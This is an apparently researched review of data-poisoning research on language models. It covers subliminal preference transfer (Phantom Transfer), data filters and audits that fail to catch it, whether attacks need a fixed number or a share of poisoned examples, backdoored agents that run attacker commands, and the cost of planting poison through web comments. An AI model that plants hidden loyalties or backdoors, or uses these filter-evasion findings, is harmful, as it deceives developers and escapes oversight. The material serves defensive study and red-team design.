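The low false positive rates may not hold on other data. The researchers applied the word-frequency and semantic filters to an unpoisoned collection of harmful requests, of the kind companies use to teach models to refuse. With the thresholds set for a 10 per cent false positive rate, the semantic filter flagged 14 per cent of this collection and the word-frequency filter flagged 78 per cent. Both filters flag data that differ from the reference set, and companies often add new training data because those data differ from what the model has already seen.

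### A preference that crosses between models

*Phantom Transfer* builds on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through text that seems unrelated to that trait. In Anthropic's example, a model prompted to love owls wrote only number sequences, and a model trained on those sequences showed a much stronger preference for owls.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem from the original research that helps explain this. If two models start from the same weights, training the second on anything the first writes moves it towards the first, provided the training step is small enough. The explanation depends on the shared starting weights, so it gives no reason to expect transfer between different model families.

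*Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025), a post by the *Insider Training* team, then described a version that did cross between model families. One commenter wanted to reserve the term "subliminal learning" for effects that don't cross, and suggested "subtle generalization" for this one. The distinction matters to a defender because if the preference spreads through some examples that hint at the target, any model could pick up the hints, but a good enough filter might find them. Another commenter doubted that removing the most obvious examples would weaken the effect much.

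*Phantom Transfer* tested this with four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. As before, a "teacher" model with a hidden fondness for the target wrote short answers to ordinary requests, this time drawn from a set of 52,000. The researchers removed any answer that matched one of about 100 patterns for that target. They also had a language model read each answer three times, and removed the answer if any reading detected the slightest fondness. The remaining answers looked harmless, such as "59°" in reply to a request to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit.

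They then trained four "student" models on the answers: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3 and OLMo-2. With Gemma-3 as the teacher and no defence, the students named the target as their favourite in 51 per cent of test questions on average. Students trained on clean answers did so less than 1 per cent of the time.

### What the filters knew, and what they caught

The word-frequency filter and the language-model judge each had two versions. The basic version was for a defender who suspects poisoning but doesn't know the method or the target. The informed version, which the study calls an "oracle", had help that no real defender could expect.

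The word-frequency filter got a clean dataset made in exactly the same way as the poisoned one but without the hidden fondness, so any difference in vocabulary between the two should come from the poison. The informed judge got a description of how the attack worked, the name of the target and a list of explicit and implicit signs to look for.

Both kinds of filter could stop older attacks. Even the basic versions removed every poisoned example in an attack that puts the same nonsense word in each one. When the poison was a set of facts that led a model to adopt Hitler's persona, both informed versions removed all of it. The informed word-frequency filter caught none of the poison in an attack involving Israeli dishes, but the informed judge caught all of it. The judge also caught all the poison in two attacks that hide the answers to multiple-choice questions in innocent-looking replies,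 and it wrongly flagged none of the 1,035 ordinary questions in each test.

Every version of both filters removed less than 6 per cent of the poisoned examples in *Phantom Transfer*. The table gives the range across the four targets and the average attack success rate in 16 models, one for each combination of student and target. Gemma-3 was the teacher throughout.

| Defence | Poisoned examples removed | Average attack success rate |
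|---|---|---|
| None | None | 51 per cent |
| Random removal | 10 per cent | 56 per cent |
| Word frequency, basic | 4.1 to 5.1 per cent | 52 per cent |
| Word frequency, informed | 4.3 to 5.4 per cent | 53 per cent |
| Judge, basic | 0.1 to 1.2 per cent | 53 per cent |
| Judge, informed | 1.4 to 5.8 per cent | 48 per cent |
| Paraphrasing | None, but every answer rewritten | 36 per cent |

The basic filters could hardly tell poison from ordinary data. The word-frequency filter wrongly flagged 3.6 per cent of a clean dataset and often reacted to harmless features such as code formatting. The basic judge flagged 7.8 per cent of the clean dataset, several times the share it flagged in any poisoned dataset.

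The informed judge found some hints. In the pro-British data it removed an answer that gave tea and rain as examples of a liquid, and in the pro-Stalin data it removed the password "Vostok77". But the attack worked almost as well without them, so the poison can't be only in answers with an obvious link to the target.

Paraphrasing tests another possible explanation, that the exact choice of words carries the preference. If so, having an unrelated model rewrite every answer should destroy it. Draganov and colleagues call the effect of paraphrasing marginal, but it lowered the attack's success rate in 15 of the 16 models compared with random removal, by an average of 20 percentage points. Wording therefore seems to carry some of the poison, though paraphrasing alone is far too weak to rely on.

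Individual results vary a lot. Removing a random tenth of the pro-Stalin data raised OLMo-2's rate from 2 to 35 per cent. This increase is more likely to be chance variation between training runs than an effect of the removal. The averages are more reliable, but the 16 models share four datasets, so they aren't 16 independent tests.

Other experiments suggest that paraphrasing isn't enough. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that paraphrased data still passed on a preference in many of the settings it tested. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a model that preferred dolphins did the paraphrasing. The student model's preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18 when it contradicted the preference. A company that paraphrases suspect data with a compromised model could therefore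 add new poison. However, this evidence comes from teachers and students built on the same model, whereas *Phantom Transfer* used a different model for the paraphrasing.

### Filters that look below the surface

A later revision of *Phantom Transfer* raised the number of defences to 11, counting random removal. Some of the additions were representation-based filters, which look for poison in the numbers a neural network uses to represent a text. The semantic filter in *Insider Training* is a simple example. These filters usually assume that poisoned examples form a cluster or differ from the rest in some shared way. That assumption is a poor fit for a dataset with no clean examples, and the filters didn't stop the attack.

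In the revision, the researchers also trained a small version of Gemma-3 as a classifier, using 12,000 labelled examples each of clean data and of the four kinds of poison. They then discarded every example it didn't classify as clean. About 4,300 examples of the pro-British poison and 12,000 of the pro-Catholic poison still got through.

According to the appendix, the classifier was right about 40 per cent of the time on new examples, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing among five categories. That is poor for a filter, but it shows that even very short answers carry a detectable trace of the poison.

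A weak signal like this could still reveal that a whole dataset is poisoned. Suppose a classifier flags 60 per cent of clean examples and 65 per cent of poisoned ones (invented figures). It would be useless for deciding which examples to delete, but in 10,000 independent examples it would flag about 6,000 if all were clean and 6,500 if all were poisoned. That difference is about ten times the chance variation, so a defender could confidently reject the dataset. The defender would need clean data of the same kind for comparison and, as in the experiment, labelled examples of the attack. A company facing a new attack wouldn't have those labelled examples.

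### Audits with and without a trigger

The researchers also audited the trained models by asking four direct questions, including what the model's favourite thing was and who or what it was loyal to, and had GPT-5 judge the replies. The table shows the results of ten audits of each model. In the version without a trigger, the model was always fond of Reagan, while in the version with one, it became fonder of Catholicism when the user mentioned Reagan.

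| Model | No trigger: judged suspicious | No trigger: Reagan named | Trigger: judged suspicious | Trigger: Reagan or Catholicism named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 | 10 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| OLMo-2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean Gemma-3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Without a trigger, a few simple questions made every poisoned model look suspicious, although the informed filters and paraphrasing had failed to stop the attack. The judge had more trouble identifying what was wrong, and never named Reagan for two of the four models. It also found something suspicious in three of the ten audits of the clean model, so nearly all its alarms would be false if poisoned models were rare.

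The audits mostly failed when the attack used a trigger. Gemma-3 still looked suspicious in eight of ten audits, but none revealed the trigger or the target. The trigger was a topic that an auditor might raise by accident, unlike a password.

Petri, the automated auditor that Lamerton and Roger also used, did poorly on both versions. When told to look for favouritism, it scored the poisoned models without a trigger between 4.0 and 6.4 out of 10 for need for attention, and the clean model 4.5. These comparisons are rough because the only clean model was a Gemma-3, so the other three poisoned models had no matching control.

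### Why give the defender unrealistic help

Tests of informed filters, like tests of informed audits, reveal the most when the defence fails. Failure is evidence against every less informed version of the same defence, whereas success would have shown little about how a company would do without knowing the attack's method and target.

The two strongest defences also showed that the poison lies neither solely in the answers that hint at the target nor solely in the wording. In a follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (2026), the researchers admitted that "we don't actually know what the poison is". One reader suggested that the preference is entangled with the structure of language, which different models learn. The researchers partly agreed, since a positive view of a political leader might come with particular word choices, but said this doesn't help to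 find the poison in a dataset.

The researchers also generated data by altering the teacher's internal activity to make it favour the target. This produced much more obvious references to the target, such as praise for "God's creation" in an answer about visiting a zoo. Yet the students trained on these data named the target or something closely related to it at most 26 per cent of the time. Obvious references are evidently not enough to make the attack work, though other ways of altering the teacher might work better.

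If a filter fails even when told what the attack is, less informed versions of the same filter should fail too, but a better judge could still succeed. The informed judge was a small model that assessed each answer separately. A stronger model that compared thousands of answers at once might notice a pattern that isn't visible in any single answer.

The attacker had also screened the data with a similar judge given similar instructions, so the low detection rate mainly shows that the two judges agreed. The screening is a fair advantage, since a real attacker could practise on any public model, but it makes the attack success rate after training better evidence than the detection rate.

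Defences that don't delete data may do better. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* describes liminal training, a modified form of fine-tuning that reduced the transfer of a preference while preserving much of what the student model was supposed to learn.

Egan and colleagues go further and recover the hidden trait without knowing in advance what it is. They have a suspect teacher produce datasets for several tasks, train a copy of the same base model on each dataset, and record how each copy's weights change. The skills needed should vary from task to task, but a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change the weights in much the same way each time.

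To find such a change, they consider directions in the space of possible weight changes. For a direction *v*, let *c̄*(*v*) be the average amount by which the models move in that direction, and Var(*v*) the variance of that amount across datasets. The inconsistency of the direction is

*ρ*(*v*) = Var(*v*) / *c̄*(*v*)².

A hidden trait should have a low *ρ* even if its effect is small. To estimate its direction, Egan and colleagues calculated *S*⁻¹Δ̄, where Δ̄ is the average weight change and *S* is a matrix describing how the changes vary between datasets. Multiplying by *S*⁻¹ shrinks the directions that vary most and leaves mainly the consistent one. When they amplified this direction, the model began to mention the trait in unrelated conversations, so they could identify it. Removing the direction weakened the trait with almost no loss of performance on the tasks.

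They demonstrated this on animal preferences, with a teacher and student that shared a base model. *Phantom Transfer* can cross between model families, where the theorem behind the method doesn't apply. The calculation also returns a direction even when no trait exists, so someone has to exaggerate that direction and judge the result.

### Fondness as a stand-in for harm

A preference for Britain is harmless and easy to measure, but it is very different from a secret loyalty. A model can name Reagan as its favourite president without acting to advance anyone's interests. The filters' failure shows that a hidden influence can get past them, but not that a complicated plan could do so in the same way.

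The revised study extends the attack beyond fondness. A version of Meta's Llama claimed to be conscious 16 per cent of the time after training on clean data and 56 per cent of the time after training on poisoned data. The rate at which it claimed to be smarter than other models or people rose from 10 to 100 per cent. These are still simple statements about the model itself, not plans that it carries out.

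The attack's success also depends heavily on its target. In a test of 30 public figures on Gemma-3-12B, six gained at least 20 percentage points in how often the model chose them as its favourite person, and the other 24 gained eight points or fewer. Figures the model seldom preferred in head-to-head comparisons, such as Al Capone and LeBron James, barely gained. An attacker may therefore find it easier to strengthen an existing leaning than to create an unpopular preference. The choice of trigger mattered too. Mentioning Reagan could make a model favour Catholicism, but mentioning Catholicism was much less effective at making it favour Reagan.

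In their follow-up post, the researchers ask whether more sophisticated goals need more poison and say nobody can yet predict how much a given goal would need. One reader objected that sophistication depends partly on the model, because a model that lacks the ability to scheme won't do so however much poison is used.

The make-up of the datasets favoured the attacker. Every example in *Phantom Transfer* came from the teacher with the hidden preference, unless the paper states otherwise, so deleting some of them couldn't reduce the poisoned share. The attack's success depended more on that share than on the number of poisoned examples. Many answers were also identical to what a clean model would write, so a filter couldn't remove them all without also removing good data. A company that knew where the dataset came from would do better to reject all of it.

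The version with a trigger is a better test in this respect, because half of its data were clean. The informed judge and paraphrasing still failed to stop the attack. But an outsider who poisons web pages would control far less than half of a company's data, and the researchers acknowledge that adding enough trusted clean data can weaken it.

The answers were also unusually short. After training, the models' replies to general questions averaged about 30 characters, compared with 270 to 510 before. Short answers give a judge little to examine. They may also limit the attacker, since requests with many possible answers, such as writing a story, transmitted the preference much better than factual questions. Ordinary training data contain longer answers, which could hold more poison but also give a judge more evidence of it.

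Draganov and colleagues say the data with a trigger look completely harmless to the human eye. They published random samples for readers to check but didn't run a formal human review. People who saw hundreds of answers together might notice a fondness for tea or for British spelling. Researchers could test this by mixing poisoned and clean datasets, asking reviewers to identify the poisoned ones, and varying how much the reviewers are told about the attack.

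Ordinary performance tests might also have shown that something was wrong. When Gemma-3 was the teacher, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56 per cent on MMLU-Pro after training on clean short answers, but only 23 to 36 per cent after training on poisoned ones. Gemma-3 itself scored 43 per cent after clean training and 9 to 27 per cent after poisoned training. The gap was much smaller when GPT-4.1 was the teacher, so a more capable teacher may avoid most of this drop. But a company that trained a comparison model on clean data would have had good reason to investigate Gemma's answers, even though it couldn't have identified the poisoned ones.

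## Does an attacker need a fixed number of poisoned examples or a share of the data?

In *Phantom Transfer*, poisoned examples made up at least half of each dataset that beat the filters. The minimum a real attacker would need depends on whether an attack takes a fixed number of poisoned examples or a fixed share of the training set.

Suppose an attack works with 1,000 poisoned examples in a set of 100,000, and the company then enlarges the set to ten million. If the attack depends on the number of poisoned examples, 1,000 will still be enough, but if it depends on their share of the data, the attacker will need 100,000. The difference is much larger in pre-training. One person could write 250 documents, but poisoning 0.1 per cent of ten trillion tokens would take ten billion tokens, or about six million documents of 1,680 tokens each.

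The answer also determines how researchers should increase the amount of poisoned data a red team can insert. They have to test on datasets far smaller than a leading company's, so they need to know whether to keep the number or the percentage of poisoned examples the same when applying their results to a larger dataset. If an exercise always trains on a million examples and raises the number of poisoned ones from 100 to 10,000, the percentage rises too, so researchers can't tell which increase made the attack work.

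### The evidence for a fixed number

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence for a fixed number in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. The text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger.

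They measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents didn't work. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (Banerjee and Aarne's calculation assumed 287,000). That was 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's, so the share fell more than twentyfold with little effect on the attack.

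The larger models also had more data, and because larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, their size could have cancelled out the dilution. To check, Souly and colleagues trained the other half of the models, which were all of the two smaller sizes, on half or double the usual amount of text and got similar results.

Their fine-tuning experiments separate the two better because the model stayed the same. They taught Llama-3.1-8B to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The same was true when they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German, with 0.1 to 5 per cent of the data poisoned.

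These behaviours are simple, and Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex ones need more poison. They also didn't put the models through realistic post-training. In a limited check, their pre-training backdoors did not survive post-training, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. So 250 documents can create a crude backdoor in a model fresh from pre-training, but the study doesn't show that they could compromise a finished assistant.

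### The evidence for a share

Draganov and colleagues got a different result in *Phantom Transfer*. Training Gemma-3 on 2,000 poisoned examples and 3,000 clean ones produced about the same bias towards Catholicism as training it on 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Doubling the number of poisoned examples made little difference while the share stayed at 40 per cent. This was a small test with one model and one target, but other work on subliminal learning also suggests that the share matters. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher almost eliminated the transfer.

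The trigger may be one reason for the difference. Clean data don't contain it, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to it. A general fondness for Catholicism has no trigger, and every clean answer trains the model to respond without that fondness.

The absence of a trigger can't be the whole explanation. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, pre-trained models on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, with no trigger. They measured how much more often each model preferred the favoured company than a clean model of the same size did. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so larger models trained on more data. This lets us compare models that trained on similar amounts of poison but at very different shares of their data.

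| Model size (parameters) | Poisoned share of tokens | Poisoned tokens (approximate) | Increase in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01 per cent | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001 per cent | 284,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1 per cent | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01 per cent | 2.8 million | 17.6 |
| 150 million | 0.01 per cent | 600,000 | 16.0 |
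| 1.3 billion | 0.001 per cent | 520,000 | 11.2 |

In the first two pairs, a tenfold difference in the poisoned share barely changed the result. In the third, the model with the smaller share shifted less, but it was also trained on slightly fewer poisoned examples. Overall, this suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, though the earlier caveat about model size still applies.

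### It may depend on which clean data are added

The content of the clean data may be a better explanation. Very few web pages compare Boeing with Airbus, so adding more web pages does little to counteract the poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, by contrast, both the clean and the poisoned examples were ordinary requests with short answers. If so, the poison's share matters only among examples similar enough to counteract it.

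Two fine-tuning experiments fit this explanation. Souly and colleagues paired every poisoned example with one in which the model refused a harmful request that had no trigger. They varied only the unrelated clean data, so the ratio of obeying to refusing examples was always one to one.

Lamerton and Roger also diluted their poison with ordinary conversations. They trained three versions of their 7-billion-parameter model on data that was 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125 per cent poison. They kept the number of times a poisoned example appeared in training at about 48,000 and roughly doubled the ordinary conversations at each step. The loyalty appeared in 61.5, 64.5 and 55.5 per cent of the test conversations meant to activate it, and these differences are within the margin of error. A fourfold dilution therefore did little harm to the attack, but they didn't test how well the attack would work with fewer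 poisoned examples.

Clarke and colleagues found that adding the right clean data can strengthen an attack. They instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists to the training data, written for other users without the German instruction, the second model answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time and answered everyone else in English.

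In another test, they kept the total at 30,000 lists. The success rate was zero with no poison, rose to 58.7 per cent when 30 per cent of the lists were poisoned, and fell back to zero when all of them were. A red team that tested its poison without any clean data would have discarded this attack.

Their explanation is that every poisoned example contains both a task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name), so the model could associate German with either. Training favours the task because it is the more prominent of the two, and ordinary conversation never involves that task. Clean examples of the same task rule it out and leave the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model,

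*L* = 1 / [1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀)],

where *L* is the fraction of the trait that appears when the trigger is present, *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for a perfect match. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists associating the trait with the task and with the trigger.

With the values they chose for illustration (*a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an *L* of 0.03. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. With only 250 poisoned examples, *L* can't exceed 0.14 however much clean data the developer adds. In this model, the number of poisoned examples limits how high *L* can go, and the amount of matching clean data determines how close it gets to that limit.

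Clarke and colleagues found the effect in an image classifier as well as in lists of numbers. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits to the classifier's training data raised a backdoor's success rate from 9.8 to 60.5 per cent. But their language models had only 4 and 8 billion parameters, and they tested fine-tuning, not pre-training. The 4-billion-parameter model also learned the German backdoor without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples.

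The answer also depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who only wants to make a model worse has to compete with everything the model learns from clean text, so the poisoned share of the data is the natural measure. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that the damage to a model's general performance grew roughly as a power of that share. Both the exponent and the overall sensitivity changed with the model's size and the length of training. But they kept the amount of text the same within each comparison, so the number of poisoned tokens rose with the share.

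### Harder behaviours need more poison

Even where the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, that number isn't always 250. Lamerton and Roger's fixed-trigger backdoor needed fewer than a thousand examples, but their narrow loyalty needed about 60,000 conversations. Many of those conversations, however, taught the model when not to act.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour that also had to survive post-training. They poisoned only the pre-training data, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent run a program of the attacker's choosing. The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each test request and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once.

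With 0.1 per cent of the data poisoned, the attack's success rate was 13.1 per cent for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9 per cent for one with 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent for one with 4 billion. The largest model ran the attacker's command in about half of its individual attempts. All three were trained on the same amounts of poisoned and clean text, so the increase came from the models' size.

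These figures are for a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request. The attack was much weaker when the trigger was a rare string, and Hu and colleagues used this version to test smaller amounts of poison. They tested one 4-billion-parameter model at each level. The success rate was 20 per cent with 0.1 per cent poison, 0.8 per cent with 0.01 per cent and 1.4 per cent with 0.0005 per cent. The smallest amount was 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish. The total amount of text never changed, so the experiment can't show whether the attack weakened because the number of poisoned documents fell or because their share of the data did.

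The design of the poison can matter more than its volume. With the natural trigger and the same 0.1 per cent share of the data, using a different style of poisoned document cut the attack's success rate from 92.7 per cent of tests to 3.2 per cent. A blue team that defeats a large volume of badly designed poison therefore learns little about what a small volume of well-designed poison would do.

Larger models can be less vulnerable than smaller ones after post-training. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, the bias towards one company faded more in the larger models. At the highest share of poisoned data, it fell from 18.6 to 7.4 percentage points in the smallest model and from 20.7 to 0.9 in the model with 709 million parameters.

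### What a filter does in each case

If an attacker needs *N* poisoned examples to reach training and a filter has a true positive rate of *t*, the attacker has to insert about *N*/(1 − *t*). To get 250 documents past a filter that catches 99 per cent of poisoned documents, the attacker would insert 25,000. On average 250 would get through, but about half the time fewer would. To be 95 per cent sure of getting at least 250 through, the attacker would need to insert roughly 27,700.

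If an attacker needs a share of the data, the filter's false positive rate also matters, because removing clean data makes the remaining poison a larger share of what is left. The table compares the fixed-number and share cases for filters that wrongly remove 5 per cent of clean data. The remaining share is calculated with the same formula as for *Insider Training*.

| Poison the filter catches | If the number matters: examples to insert so that 250 survive | If the share matters: what a 40 per cent share becomes |
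|---|---|---|
| 5.8 per cent | 265 | 39.8 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 2,500 | 6.6 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 25,000 | 0.7 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 250,000 | 0.07 per cent |

The first row uses the best detection rate that any of the main filters achieved against *Phantom Transfer*, which came from a judge that was told about the attack and its target. A filter with that detection rate is nearly useless whether the attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned examples or a share of the data. A filter can even raise the poisoned share if it removes a larger fraction of the clean data than of the poison. The judge that wasn't told about the attack removed 0.3 per cent of the pro-Catholic poison and 7.8 per cent of a clean dataset. At those rates, a poisoned share of 40 per cent would rise to 41.9 per cent.

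A filter that removes 99 per cent of poisoned examples helps much more if an attack depends on their share of the data than if it depends on their number. If the share matters, an attacker who needs 40 per cent of the filtered data to be poisoned would have to control more than 98 per cent of the original data, which few could do. If the number matters, the attacker can insert 100 times as many poisoned examples, provided nobody notices.

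Both calculations assume that the filter misses poison at random. If it always misses a certain kind of document, an attacker who discovers that kind needs to insert only 250 of them. Practising against the filter can therefore save the attacker from inserting a hundred times as many documents. An exercise that varies the number of documents but doesn't let the attacker practise could make the filter look far better than it is.

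Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that replacing poisoned examples with clean ones can make an attack more successful. Suppose a company's 30,000 lists were all poisoned, and it filtered out 70 per cent of them and replaced those with clean lists of the same kind. This would recreate the mixture in which the attack worked best, and the attack's success rate would rise from zero to about 59 per cent.

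### More poison gives the defender more to find

Using more poisoned examples usually strengthens the attack, but it also makes the attack easier to detect. Lamerton and Roger tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5 as a data monitor. It read 100 random conversations from each of the three diluted datasets and rated how concerning each conversation was on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Poisoned share | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, actually poisoned |
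|---|---|---|
| 12.5 per cent | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25 per cent | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125 per cent | 3 | 1 |

The proportion of correct alarms fell from 71 to 60 to 33 per cent, but the samples are far too small to establish a trend. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 29 to 96 per cent for five correct alarms out of seven, and about 1 to 91 per cent for one out of three. The monitor raised exactly two false alarms each time. The proportion probably fell because there was less poison in the sample, not because the monitor got worse at recognising it.

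Even the weakest result would be useful to a company. Lamerton and Roger point out that one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation, and that the most diluted dataset contained tens of thousands of exposures to poison. A person who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one poisoned example.

An attack that needs only 250 documents leaves the defender far fewer poisoned documents to find than one that needs a share of the data. In a hypothetical corpus of ten billion documents, someone would have to read about 120 million at random to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a poisoned one. A monitor that caught 40 per cent of the poisoned documents and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the clean ones would raise 100 correct alarms and 200 million false ones. The defender would have to look for something the poisoned documents have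 in common, such as a repeated string or a shared source.

### How much an outsider can insert

An outside attacker can choose how much poison to publish, but not how much of it enters training. Graf and colleagues estimated how much would get through if the attacker posted it in comments on other people's web pages. To avoid harming real sites, they used saved copies of pages, replaced existing comments with poison, and ran the pages through the tools that prepare data for Olmo 3, an open model.

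They multiplied three probabilities. About 3.4 per cent of the 181,857 pages they scanned had comments. The software that extracts text from a page kept the poisoned comment 71.9 per cent of the time, and 5.5 per cent of the resulting documents passed the filters for language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent.

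At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into training, and could automate the posting. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments.

This probably makes the attack look easier than it is. The comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, the attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments, which would take attempts on more than six million pages. Many sites also block automated posting, and companies may filter more strictly than the open pipeline does. Some companies rewrite web pages with a language model before training on them. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims.

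If an attack needed 0.1 per cent of a ten-trillion-token corpus, the same outsider would have to try commenting on about 150 billion pages. Comments could never supply that much poisoned text, so researchers could concentrate on insiders and smaller datasets. Outsiders remain a serious concern in pre-training mainly because the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more there than their share of the data.

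### Raising the volume in an exercise

Researchers can separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the data by varying both the number and the size of the dataset. The smallest useful design tests two numbers of poisoned examples at each of two dataset sizes and gives the resulting share for each of the four combinations.

| Total training examples | 1,000 poisoned | 10,000 poisoned |
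|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 1 million | 0.1 per cent | 1 per cent |

If the attack works equally well at both dataset sizes whenever the number of poisoned examples is the same, its success depends on the number. If the two 1 per cent cells match and the others differ, it depends on the share. The researchers should run the grid once with unrelated clean data and once with clean data that resemble the poison, because the answer may change. They also need to control for the length of training, since a larger dataset usually means more training steps. Clarke and colleagues did this by training a model on the poison alone for as many steps as their largest mixture took, and the model still never answered in German.

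To simulate an outsider, the researchers could limit the number of pages the red team may try to poison, then run those pages through a copy of the company's pipeline to see which remain. To simulate an insider who can edit a fine-tuning set, they should limit both the number and the share of poisoned examples. They should also let the red team use less poison than the limit allows and choose which clean examples surround it. An insider who understood Clarke and colleagues' result might add clean data to make the attack work, and a filter designed to remove only poison would leave that data in.

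## Can a beaten defence be repaired without knowing the trigger?

Once an attack has beaten the defence, the researchers in Davidson's loop freeze the attack and let the blue team repair the defence. The blue team can improve its detection, try to remove the backdoor without finding it, or ask the company for extra security. It must do this without knowing the trigger, because a real company wouldn't know it. Freezing the attack should therefore mean keeping its method but drawing a new trigger for each run. Otherwise the blue team could win by searching for the trigger it saw last time.

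### Searching for the trigger

Hughes and colleagues used their ToxScreen models to test whether a defender can recover a trigger without any training data, given the weights and knowledge of which behaviour to look for. A blue team under Plan B is in much the same position after a defeat, because it has learned what the attack does but won't know the next password.

The simplest way to look for the trigger is a vocabulary scan, which adds one candidate token at a time to test prompts and counts how often the bad behaviour appears. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, on roughly 150 prompts each. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

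Putting the real trigger on the list made the test easier, but not by much if the trigger is a single token. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a defender could try them all with around five times the compute. A two-token trigger would mean 16 billion candidates, and longer passwords would have too many candidates to try.

A high rank can also be meaningless. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the trigger ranked first with a success rate of 97 per cent, but half of the random tokens also got the model to obey at least 53 per cent of harmful requests. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the trigger ranked 345th. A model this easy to jailbreak might fail an audit anyway, but the failure wouldn't help the blue team repair it.

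Prompt optimisation builds a candidate trigger instead of picking one from a list. It starts with an arbitrary string and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the model's gradients to find swaps that make a harmful answer more likely. Hughes and colleagues never recovered a planted trigger this way. The search accepts any string that produces a harmful answer, and many strings can jailbreak a model without using the backdoor.

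To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they turned to curvature, which here means how the influence of the weights changes when the prompt changes. They first measure how strongly the model's internal state points towards refusing. When the model refuses a request, this measure depends heavily on certain weights, and the dependence is sensitive to the prompt. Call the strength of this link *κ*. They expected a jailbreak to weaken the refusal but leave most of the link intact, and a planted trigger to bypass the refusal weights altogether, so that *κ* collapses. For each candidate *c*, they calculate

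*r*(*c*) = *κ*(prompt with *c*) / *κ*(prompt without *c*),

and treat a low value as a sign of a planted trigger.

In their LessWrong post, Hughes and colleagues reported that a vocabulary scan using curvature recovered the trigger 42 per cent of the time, against 0 per cent for two versions of prompt optimisation. The scan had an easier task, since it only had to choose from a list. The full paper doesn't repeat the 42 per cent figure and uses curvature only to filter a shortlist. The defender shortlists every candidate that works on at least 30 per cent of prompts, then discards those with an *r* above 0.80. This removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

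Removing most of the false candidates may not be enough. At least 12,000 random tokens would make the shortlist for the 8-billion-parameter model described above. If the curvature test discarded 99 per cent of them, the blue team would still have at least 120 false candidates.

The blue team may not need the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can also set off a backdoor. When Hughes and colleagues trained a model to respond to various phrases for Joe Biden, mentions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered the response up to 97 per cent of the time. An inexact guess can therefore expose a backdoor, but blocking only the string the blue team finds won't disable it.

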